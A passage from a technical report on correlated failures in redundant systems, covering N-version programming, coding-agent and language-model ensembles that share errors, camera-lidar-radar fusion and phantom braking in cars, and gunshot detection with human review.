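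*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the design as follows. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that checks radar data against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to authorise a missile launch. Only versions that passed 200 random tests entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's output.

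Their statistical test starts from each version's own failure rate. If the rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, independent versions would all succeed on an input with probability

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

A similar sum gives P₁, the chance that exactly one version fails. The chance that at least two fail on the same input is then 1 − P₀ − P₁, and multiplying this by the million test inputs gives the expected number of joint failures. The actual number was so much higher that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

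Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", in a passage that the engineering writer Jack Ganssle quotes. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

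The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the task hard.

### Why hard inputs break independence

Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 why engineers should expect joint failures even from teams that never communicate. Imagine all the versions that a development process could produce, and let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen one fails on input x. A high θ means that the input is hard. Two versions chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

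P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ,

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. If failures were independent across inputs, the chance would be only (E θ)². The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common.

Suppose 1% of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0.001. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599 of inputs, or about 0.6%. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.00599² = 0.000036 of them. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.0025, about 70 times as many. By the formula in the first section, their errors have a correlation of 0.41, even though the versions fail independently on any given input. Storms correlated the errors of the two sensors in that section in the same way.

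Adding a third version and taking a majority vote would hardly help. On a hard input, each of the three versions fails half the time, and so does their majority. The overall failure rate falls only from 0.60% to 0.50%, but it would fall to 0.01% if the versions failed independently. On inputs where θ is above 0.5, the majority is wrong more often than a single version.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from deliberately different methods. If method A finds an input hard with probability θ_A(x) of failure, and method B with θ_B(x), then

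P(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two methods fail together less often than expected under independence if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, if each method has its own 1% of hard inputs and the two groups do not overlap, joint failures occur on 0.000011 of the inputs, less than a third of the rate expected under independence. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, joint failures are about 35 times as common as expected under independence. To do better than independence, they must share fewer than one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

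Engineers can rarely confirm by testing that a pair of very reliable programs is as reliable as independence predicts. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software needs. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs, independence predicts that they will fail together once in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher takes about 300 million tests without a joint failure, or about 570 years at one test a minute.

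### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and test software. They kept the original specification, the 200 entry tests and the million random inputs. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the entry tests.

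Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if their failures were independent. That ratio understates the problem because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Within each programming language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as expected under independence.

Changing the language or the agent did little to make programs fail on different inputs. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Failures matched exactly in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

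Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For two other conditions, the specification was ambiguous because it allowed two ways of measuring an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding. Such an ambiguity carries over to every version, however different the programmers are.

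Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one poor program, which caused more than half of all single-program failures. Voting could not remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs contained it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The accepted programs from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, never failed, so choosing that system would have worked better than voting. But nobody could have known this from the 200 entry tests, because all 48 programs had passed them.

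A larger study covers many small tasks instead of one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They measured how much of the improvement that independence would bring a majority vote actually achieved:

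effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five, but below 0.3 when one model had written the whole group. Using five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 0.88 to 0.91, which implies that programs with independent errors would have raised it to about 0.95. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the instructions. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Testing which inputs make programs fail together can therefore miss some of the faults they share.

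### Training models to differ

A designer has more control over learned models than over human teams, because the training procedure can make the members of an ensemble differ. *Self-Error Adjustment* (Zou, 2025) reviews the standard methods. Bagging trains each member on its own random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, and averages the outputs or takes a vote. A random forest applies bagging to decision trees and also restricts which input variables each tree can use at each step. Boosting trains the members one after another, with each new member concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Stacking combines models of different types and trains another model to weigh their outputs.

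Random sampling gives each member fewer distinct examples to learn from. A sample drawn with replacement, as large as the original training set, contains about 63% of the distinct examples. The PhysioNet training set for heart monitor alarms had 22 true asystole alarms, so a typical member would be trained on about 14 of them. Sampling also can't add examples that are missing from the whole training set. If none of the 22 patients had a pacemaker, every member would lack examples of true asystole alarms in patients with pacemakers.

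Giving models different input variables may reduce the correlation between their errors less than a designer expects. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict Californian house prices, leaving a different variable out of each. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. Removing one variable makes little difference to the result when the remaining variables are good predictors.

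Negative correlation learning acts on the errors directly. It adds a penalty to each member's training objective when its errors resemble those of the others. Zou's variant shows the trade-off clearly. Let e be one member's error on an example and S the sum of the other members' errors. Training then minimises

e² + 2k × e × S,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. If k = 0, each member tries only to be accurate. If k = 1, each member tries to make the ensemble's average accurate. For a given S, the minimum is at e = −kS. Suppose the other members' errors add up to +3. With k = 1, the best error for this member is −3, because that brings the average exactly to the truth. A perfect prediction would leave the average too high. The training has made this member less accurate for the sake of the ensemble.

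When detectors vote on whether to raise an alarm, their errors cannot cancel the way opposite errors do in an average of numbers. In a window without an event, the only possible mistake is a false alarm, so two detectors cannot be wrong in opposite directions. Voting therefore helps only if the detectors make their mistakes in different windows. Even then, making one detector differ from the others may do more harm than good if it becomes much less accurate.

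### What diversity measures miss

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how much the members of an ensemble differ. A simple one, the disagreement measure, is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two classifiers is right. Another is the correlation between the two classifiers' errors. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten such measures in 2003 and doubted that they were much use for building real ensembles, because they were only weakly related to the ensemble's accuracy.

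A small example shows how this can happen. Two ensembles of three classifiers each judge ten inputs:

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 4 inputs | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 of 10 |
| Ensemble B | 2 inputs | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 10 |

If the split inputs fall evenly among the members, then in both ensembles every classifier is right six times out of ten, and every pair disagrees on four inputs and has an error correlation of 0.17. Yet B's majority is right twice as often as A's. A's correct answers come either from all three classifiers, when two would be enough, or from a single one that the others outvote.

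Which ensemble is better also depends on the voting rule. Suppose all ten inputs are real events, and any one detector can raise the alarm. Ensemble A then catches all ten, while ensemble B misses two. A designer comparing ensembles should therefore measure the complete system's errors under the voting rule it will use, rather than rely on a general diversity score.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

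Shared errors are easiest to study in large language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

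A good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer, so comparing agreement across pairs of models is more informative than comparing it with random choice. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for a shared developer. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer in more than 99% of cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

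These shared errors matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, grading other models' answers against the judge's own. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted wrong answers as correct when the judge had given them too. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own company or family.

Hossain and colleagues, whose language-model judges appeared in the first section, found that the developer mattered less. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 among strong judges from different companies and 0.40 among three strong judges from Google, but only 0.07 between a strong judge and a weak one. Adjusting for how hard each case was for the weak judges left the correlation among the strong ones almost unchanged. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the same inputs seem to be hard for strong models whichever company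 built them, and different inputs seem to be hard for weak models.

The 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also grouped by ability more than by developer. When they failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is why their majority vote scored lower (84.3%) than the best model (90.5%). The hardest questions show several shared causes of failure. Some asked about a document the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling from after their training. In another, the correct answer was "none of the above", which models tended to avoid. One question contained a contradiction that the reviewers had overlooked. Another model with the same information would probably have failed many of these questions too.

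### Averages that stay wrong

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured shared error directly. They asked 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and collected about 2.5 million answers. Because the answers were numbers, they could split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from one answer to the next. The common part made up about 91% of the variance.

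Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from answer to answer. Teams of 30 copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. The reduction was small because the model's average answer was itself wrong. On any given question, the deviations of individual answers from that average were practically uncorrelated, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

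After the copies discussed their answers for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the shared error was almost the same as before. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much more confident without good reason. Mixing five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

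Correlations between forecasting errors can overstate how similar models' mistakes are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* collected probability forecasts for 568 events from three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The study defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so the correlation is high even between forecasters with nothing else in common.

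Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters independently give random numbers around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29 = 0.86, which is higher than the models' 0.77. Holding the outcome fixed, as in the first section, would remove the correlation caused by the shared outcome. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

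A comparison from epidemic forecasting also needs correcting. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examine the ensemble of 28 models that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used for COVID-19. The ensemble's error was 34% smaller than that of a baseline forecast, which assumed that the latest figure would not change. The reduction was 33% for the best single model and 13% for the median model. Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 models, each only 5% better than the baseline, could together have reduced the error by 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

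The 97% figure comes from dividing the typical error by 28. Averaging 28 independent errors divides the variance by 28, but it divides the typical error only by the square root of 28, about 5.3. That would give an improvement of about 82%, still far above 34%.

The corrected calculation also comes close to the actual improvement of 34%. Dudley and Eisenberg found an average error correlation of about 0.60 in a group of the models. With that correlation, the variance formula from the first section gives an improvement of about 32% for a combination of 28 models of median accuracy. The match may be partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases, while the 34% appears to come from a study of forecasts of deaths.

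### From language models to sensors

These language models and forecasting systems are not sensor classifiers, so their correlation figures should not be used in calculations for an alarm system. Most large language models learn from much of the same public text, whereas two companies may train their detectors on separate recordings. The tests also contain many hard questions and few rare events, and a model that is wrong on a tenth of legal questions is a poor guide to a detector that is wrong in one quiet window in a thousand.

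Some of the measurements have no counterpart in an alarm system. A classifier that answers only "alarm" or "no alarm" has one possible wrong answer in any window, so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree, and Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for every pair. How often both are wrong is what matters for alarms, and Kim and colleagues deliberately left that out of the measure. Hossain and colleagues studied yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to alarm decisions, but their figures do not separate false alarms from misses.

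Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to detectors too, because it requires only that some inputs are harder than others. Separately built detectors will miss some of the same events if weak signals are hard for all of them, and will raise some of the same false alarms if they all mistake the same kind of noise for an event. Detectors of rare events can also share mistakes because they were trained on the same data. Recordings of rare events are scarce, so separate teams often use the same public collection, as many researchers on heart monitors have done.

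In these tests, every language model received the same question, so if the question lacked a necessary document, no model had it. Two sensors, however, can receive different information about the same event. A loose electrode makes a window hard for a classifier that reads the ECG but leaves it easy for one that reads the pulse. In that situation, Littlewood and Miller's covariance can be small or even negative. This is much less likely with a second model that reads the same ECG, even if a different team built it.

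### What an ensemble can still gain

Most of the disappointing results compare an ensemble with its best member. A designer often doesn't know in advance which member will be best, and the best one on last year's data may not stay the best. In that case the average member is a fairer comparison, and ensembles usually beat it. The 15 models answered an average of 74.6% of the questions about Colombian law correctly. Their majority vote scored almost ten percentage points higher and beat 11 of the 15 models. The epidemic ensemble was far better than the median model and slightly better than the best one.

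Choosing models that share few errors can recover some of the accuracy that a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. Turkmen and colleagues tested this with 12 language models and 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answers, given those of the models already chosen. The resulting group of five was wrong on 16.3% of the questions. The five most accurate models combined were wrong on 17.0%, no better than the best single model (about 16.9%).

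Choosing models mainly for their differences worked less well. A rival method that penalised similar answers chose a model that was only 66% accurate as its second member, and the method's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Larger groups also ran short of data, because the answers of 12 models can form 4,096 patterns, and many of these occurred too rarely to learn what they meant.

That shortage would be worse for an alarm system, but only for misses. Quiet windows are plentiful, so a designer can measure shared false alarms directly. In the first section's example, a correlation of 0.1 made joint false alarms about eleven times as common, which would be obvious in 100,000 quiet windows. Shared misses, however, can only occur during real events. Two detectors that each miss 5% of events would both miss one event in 400 if their misses were independent, and about one in 140 if the correlation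 were 0.1. With 22 recorded events, as in the asystole training data, a designer would probably see no joint miss in either case.

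## Cameras, lidar and radar in vehicles

Many cars brake automatically when their software predicts a collision. The software detects obstacles using a camera, often a radar and, in some vehicles, a lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser light. The three sensors rely on different physics, but they share a vehicle, the weather and sometimes a classifier, so their errors can be correlated. A false alarm makes the car brake before anyone can question it.

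### What each sensor measures

A camera records visible light. It gives the most detail about what an object is, but the software has to estimate its distance. Glare, darkness, fog and raindrops on the lens degrade the image.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Lidar works in the dark, but fog, rain and snow scatter its light. Dark surfaces return little of the light, and a wet road can absorb so much that the ground disappears from the data.

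A radar uses radio waves to measure distance, direction and speed. It works well in darkness and most weather, but shows less detail than a camera or lidar. Its echoes can bounce off a building or barrier and arrive late, which creates a "ghost" object where there is nothing.

Fog can weaken a camera and a lidar at the same time, but it hardly affects radar. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulate faults in sensors that observe a vehicle's surroundings. They model fog with a standard formula in which the share of light that survives a distance r is e^(−σr), where σ measures the density of the fog. A lidar pulse travels there and back, so its share is e^(−2σr). If visibility is 100 metres, σ is about 0.039 per metre. An object 50 metres away then keeps 14% of its contrast for a camera and returns 2% of the laser light that it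 would in clear air. The formula is too simple to predict when a real lidar loses an object, but the same σ appears in both calculations.

### One network or separate channels

A single neural network that receives all the sensor data can combine a faint radar echo with a blurred camera outline in the same place, and it can learn to rely more on the radar in fog. But, like any single model, it has no protection against its own flaws.

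Separate channels, in which each sensor or group of sensors has its own network, avoid that weakness but can miss an object that is just below the threshold in every channel. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) also describes committees of several networks, which can be used in either design. It notes that engineers have to test a single network as a whole but may be able to test separate channels one at a time.

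Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, has promoted a design with two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each is meant to perceive the surroundings well enough for the car to drive without the other. In thick fog, however, the second channel would depend mainly on its radar, because fog degrades lidar as well as cameras.

### Multiplying the failure rates

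The safety argument for separate channels is that their failure rates multiply if they fail independently. If each of two channels overlooks a dangerous obstacle in one hour out of 10,000, a vehicle that reacts to either channel would fail in one hour out of 100 million. Engineers could then show that the vehicle is very safe by showing that each channel is moderately safe, which takes far less driving.

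Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much driving this could save. Germany had about one road death per 250 million kilometres driven in 2019. They assumed that people would expect automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer, and that perception errors should cause at most half of the remaining deaths. That allows one death from a perception error per 5 billion kilometres.

If the true rate were equal to the target of one death per 5 billion kilometres, a test of that length would pass without a death 37% of the time, so passing would prove little. A test three times as long would pass only 5% of the time, so demonstrating the target with 95% confidence takes about 15 billion kilometres without a death. Checking the perception system on one image every ten metres over that distance would mean labelling 1.5 trillion images, at a cost of more than €1 trillion. These figures use the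 most favourable assumptions that Gottschalk and colleagues considered.

Two independent channels could each fail once in about 71,000 kilometres and still fail together only once in about 5 billion, the square of 71,000. Testing both would take about 520,000 kilometres in total. For the same joint failure rate, testing three channels would take about 15,000.

These figures count two failures as simultaneous if they happen within the same kilometre. If they had to happen within the same ten metres, the required distance would be ten times shorter. But ten metres would be too short a window for a dirty lens, which can impair a camera for many kilometres, and the other channel could fail anywhere along that stretch.

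Even a weak correlation removes most of the reduction in required distance. A correlation of 0.01 raises the distance from 520,000 kilometres to about 370 million, by the first section's formula for joint errors. Most of the reduction remains only if the correlation is about as small as each channel's failure rate per kilometre, which here is 0.000014.

Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence in software applies here too, because proving from test drives alone that the correlation is this low would take about as much driving as testing the whole vehicle directly. Separate channels may still make a vehicle much safer.

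### How often vision networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how strongly the errors of separately trained networks are correlated. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or the subjects of tiny colour photographs. The two networks in a pair could differ in their training images, their architecture (one had an additional layer) and the method of setting their initial weights. The table gives the correlation between their errors, averaged over ten runs:

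| What differed between the two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only random variation in training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and method of setting initial weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation somewhat, but changing the architecture or the initial weights made practically no difference. When Gottschalk and colleagues grouped images by how uncertain the networks were, the correlation was still about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident groups. The correlation therefore did not come only from some images being harder than others, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Ambiguous or mislabelled images may explain part of this, but the high correlation among confident classifications is a bad sign for any system that treats two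 of them as strong confirmation.

Training the networks to make different mistakes had limited success. A mild penalty on shared errors lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different views worked better. Five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude imitation of different sensors, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. Each network was wrong about a quarter of the time. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1% of the digits, but they were all wrong on about 3%.

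These experiments date from 2021, and the networks were much simpler than those in vehicles. They were wrong on 9% to 34% of the letters and photographs, so the correlations may not apply to a channel that fails once in 71,000 kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. But the results show that separate training is not enough to make errors independent. A useful figure for a vehicle would have to come from driving data, with its channels running side by side and false alarms and misses counted separately.

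### Faults that reach several sensors

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by cause, which makes it easier to see which faults extra sensors may not protect against. Direct sunlight can blind a camera without affecting a radar's distance measurements, so a second sensor helps in that case. But they list rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt as problems for cameras, lidar and radar. For example, spray from one lorry could cover every sensor at the front of a car.

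Calibration drift is harder to notice. To combine sensors, the software needs the exact direction each one points, which vibration, heat or a repair can change. If a sensor turns by one degree, an object 100 metres ahead appears to move sideways by about 1.7 metres, roughly half the width of a lane. The images and lidar points still look normal, so checks on each sensor alone find nothing wrong. Weighting the sensors by reliability does not correct the error either, because neither appears unreliable.

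The effect of a misaligned sensor depends on how the system combines its sensors. If two sensors must agree on an obstacle's position, misalignment can make one pedestrian appear as two unconfirmed objects, and the car may not brake. If one sensor is enough to trigger braking, misalignment can make a parked car beside the lane appear to be in the lane and cause unneeded braking.

Timing errors have a similar effect. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a delay of 0.1 seconds shifts the measured position of a stationary obstacle by three metres. Software can detect many such delays by checking when each measurement was made, but it has to compare the sensors with each other to detect calibration drift.

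Weather can also expose wear that causes little trouble on a dry day. A small crack in a camera lens may let in moisture, which scatters light across the image. In fog, a worn lidar scanner can produce shifting blind spots that are hard to distinguish from normal changes in the scene. Engineers who test new cars in fog and old cars in sunshine could miss both problems. Possenti and colleagues worked out these combinations from faults that other researchers had studied one at a time, so they cannot say how often the combinations occur.

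Their software can add 94 simulated faults to recorded driving data. This could help researchers measure how errors coincide, but the paper only illustrates the faults on single images or scans and does not measure any detector's errors. The software treats the camera, lidar and radar recordings separately, so to imitate a common cause, a tester has to schedule related faults in all three at the same time.

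### Choosing classifiers by their shared errors

In *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty*, Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues (2023) measured errors across two kinds of sensor, though not on a road. Microphones and a ground-vibration sensor recorded vehicles driving around a US army research site. Neural networks then judged whether each one-second sample contained a target vehicle. The researchers selected 1,800 samples, 600 of which contained a target.

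They report correlations between the classifiers' outputs, which include agreement on correct answers. The outputs of a sound-only and a vibration-only classifier had a correlation of 0.57. But the paper also gives the number of samples for each combination of verdicts, with and without a target, so it is possible to calculate the correlation between the errors:

| Pair of classifiers | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses | Correlation of misses |
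|---|---|---|---|
| One uses sound, the other vibration | 45 | 51 | 0.05 |
| Both use both signals, different architectures | 13 | 54 | 0.54 |
| Both use both signals, different training methods | 10 | 56 | 0.69 |

The sound-only and vibration-only classifiers missed targets almost independently. Their false alarms had a correlation of about 0.04, although that figure is based on only two joint false alarms. The sound-only classifier missed 36% of targets and the vibration-only classifier 21%, but together they missed 8.5%, fewer than any other pair, including pairs of much more accurate classifiers. However, their combined false-alarm rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.0% for the pair in the last row.

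This is the best evidence here for using different kinds of sensor, but it doesn't support the argument about test distances. A correlation of 0.05 is thousands of times too high for that argument to hold, and 600 targets are far too few to show that the true value is lower. Some targets were also hard to detect with either signal. Of the 51 that both single-signal classifiers missed, three classifiers that used both signals detected only 15.

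Abdelzaher and colleagues use their measurements to decide which classifiers a computer should run when time is short. The system raises an alarm if any of the classifiers it runs detects a target, so each additional classifier can reduce misses, but it takes time and can add false alarms. Engineers run every classifier on the same labelled samples, then calculate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate of every possible group. Five classifiers form 32 groups, counting the empty one. This method does not need to assume that the classifiers' errors are independent, because it counts the errors that coincided.

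In one example, the system must finish within 50 milliseconds and miss no more than 8.5% of targets. A designer who assumed independent errors would choose the pair in the last row of the table, which has the lowest false-alarm rate, and expect it to miss 1.6% of targets. The pair actually missed 9.3%, which is over the limit.

The scheduling method starts with the same two classifiers and adds a third, a simpler network that uses both signals. Before each step, the computer checks whether it would still have time to meet the miss limit if the next classifier ran as slowly as possible. If the first classifier takes longer than about 21 milliseconds, the computer skips the second and runs the vibration-only classifier and the simpler network instead, because these are certain to finish in time.

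When the classifiers run at their usual speed, the flexible plan has a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best group chosen in advance that is certain to finish in time. If the first classifier is slow, the substitute group has a rate of 6.2%, so the flexible plan occasionally does worse than the group chosen in advance. Over 1,000 trials with different limits, the flexible plan averaged 5.2%, compared with 6.2% for groups chosen in advance and 4.8% for an ideal scheduler given every running time beforehand.

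The researchers chose the groups and calculated their error rates on the same samples, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The researchers also assume that conditions in use match those samples. If fog or a worn sensor changes which errors coincide, the table of groups no longer applies. Even the reported error rates are far too high for a car. With a false-alarm rate of 3.1% per second, it would brake about twice a minute on an empty road.

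### Braking for nothing

Drivers call unneeded automatic emergency braking "phantom braking". The car is responding to a false alarm, and the main danger is that the vehicle behind will hit it.

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Tesla had begun to leave out the radar in 2021, so some of these cars relied on cameras alone. The complaints do not establish whether the missing radar was to blame, and NHTSA was also investigating Honda cars that had both a camera and a radar. That investigation covered nearly 3 million vehicles by 2024. A second sensor does not prevent complaints, perhaps because a car designed to brake when either sensor detects an obstacle will still brake when only one of them is wrong.

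NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, as issued, was to apply to most new cars and light trucks from September 2029. It includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadwork trenches, which can produce a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds more than slight braking. The tests cover two well-known causes of false alarms, but a car that brakes without reason once in 1,000 hours could easily pass both.

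A driver has too little time to confirm an emergency before the car brakes. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 45 metres while a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. In many cars the driver can override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but by then the car has started to slow down.

Trying to avoid unneeded braking can also be deadly. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that the car would not react violently to false alarms. The company relied on the human operator to take over, but she was looking at her phone. More sensors would probably not have helped, because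 the failures came after detection.

### One channel or two

Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the two simplest voting rules as OR (either channel is enough) and AND (both must agree). The argument for multiplying failure rates assumes an OR rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million cars each drive for an hour a day, and that each of two channels in a car reports a false obstacle for one second in every 1,000 hours. If the cars brake when either channel reports an obstacle (an OR rule), the fleet brakes unnecessarily about 2,000 times a day. If they brake only when both channels do (an AND rule) and the errors are independent, this happens about once in ten years. But if the false alarms have a correlation of 0.1, it happens about 100 times a day even with the AND rule.

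Suppose these cars face 100 real emergencies a day, and each channel misses one emergency in 1,000, again with a correlation of 0.1. The OR rule misses about one emergency every 100 days, and the AND rule misses about one every five days. Switching from OR to AND prevents about 1,800 unnecessary brakings a day and causes one more missed emergency for every 10,000 brakings prevented.

The better rule depends on how often unneeded braking causes serious harm and on who else can react. A driver who is watching the road may still prevent a crash when the system misses an obstacle, which favours the AND rule. A driverless car has no such backup, so the case for braking when only one channel detects an obstacle is stronger.

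The choice of classifiers can matter as much as the rule for combining them. When Abdelzaher and colleagues ran all seven of their classifiers and let any one raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate was 12% and the miss rate 5.3%. Requiring two to agree cut the false-alarm rate to 3.4% but raised the miss rate to 8.2%. The three classifiers from the scheduling example did slightly better on both, at 3.1% and 8.0%, even though any one of them could raise the alarm.

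A car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. If one channel reports an obstacle, the car could warn the driver and brake gently, then brake hard if the other channel confirms it. A second report from the same channel is weaker confirmation, because successive images show almost the same scene and are likely to produce the same mistake. However, a car that needs to stop within its shortest possible distance has no time to wait for the other channel.

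## Gunshot and gun detection with human reviewers

Police take minutes to reach a suspected shooting, so a person has time to check the alarm first, whereas a car has to brake at once. In the United States, people review alarms from ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire in city streets, and from companies such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes, which use security cameras to detect guns in schools. The reviewer judges the same recording or image that triggered the alarm, so the reviewer and the machine can make the same mistake. When the reviewer is right, the review still helps only if the result reaches the people who act on the alarm.

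### How microphones locate a bang

SoundThinking, the Californian company that owns ShotSpotter, installs microphones across a district. When the software detects a possible gunshot, it calculates where the sound came from, mainly using the times it reached different microphones. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so if it reaches one microphone a second before another, the source is about 343 metres closer to the first. This places the source somewhere on a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source lies where the two cross.

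Further microphones provide a check on the calculated location. With n microphones, the system has n − 1 independent time differences. Solving for the source's two coordinates uses two of them, which leaves n − 3 to test the result. A disturbance at a single microphone is very unlikely to fit, as with the phones that detect earthquakes.

Agreement between microphones therefore shows that there was a bang, and where, but not that a gun caused it. A firework also makes a short, loud sound that carries a long way, so it reaches every microphone at times that fit a single location. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) notes that the company acknowledges fireworks as a possible source of false alarms. More microphones would locate the firework more precisely but would not identify it, just as more seismometers could not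 show that the shaking in Lebanon came from an explosion. A nearby microphone may record details that help, but for telling a gun from a firework, ten microphones are much closer to one independent detector than to ten.

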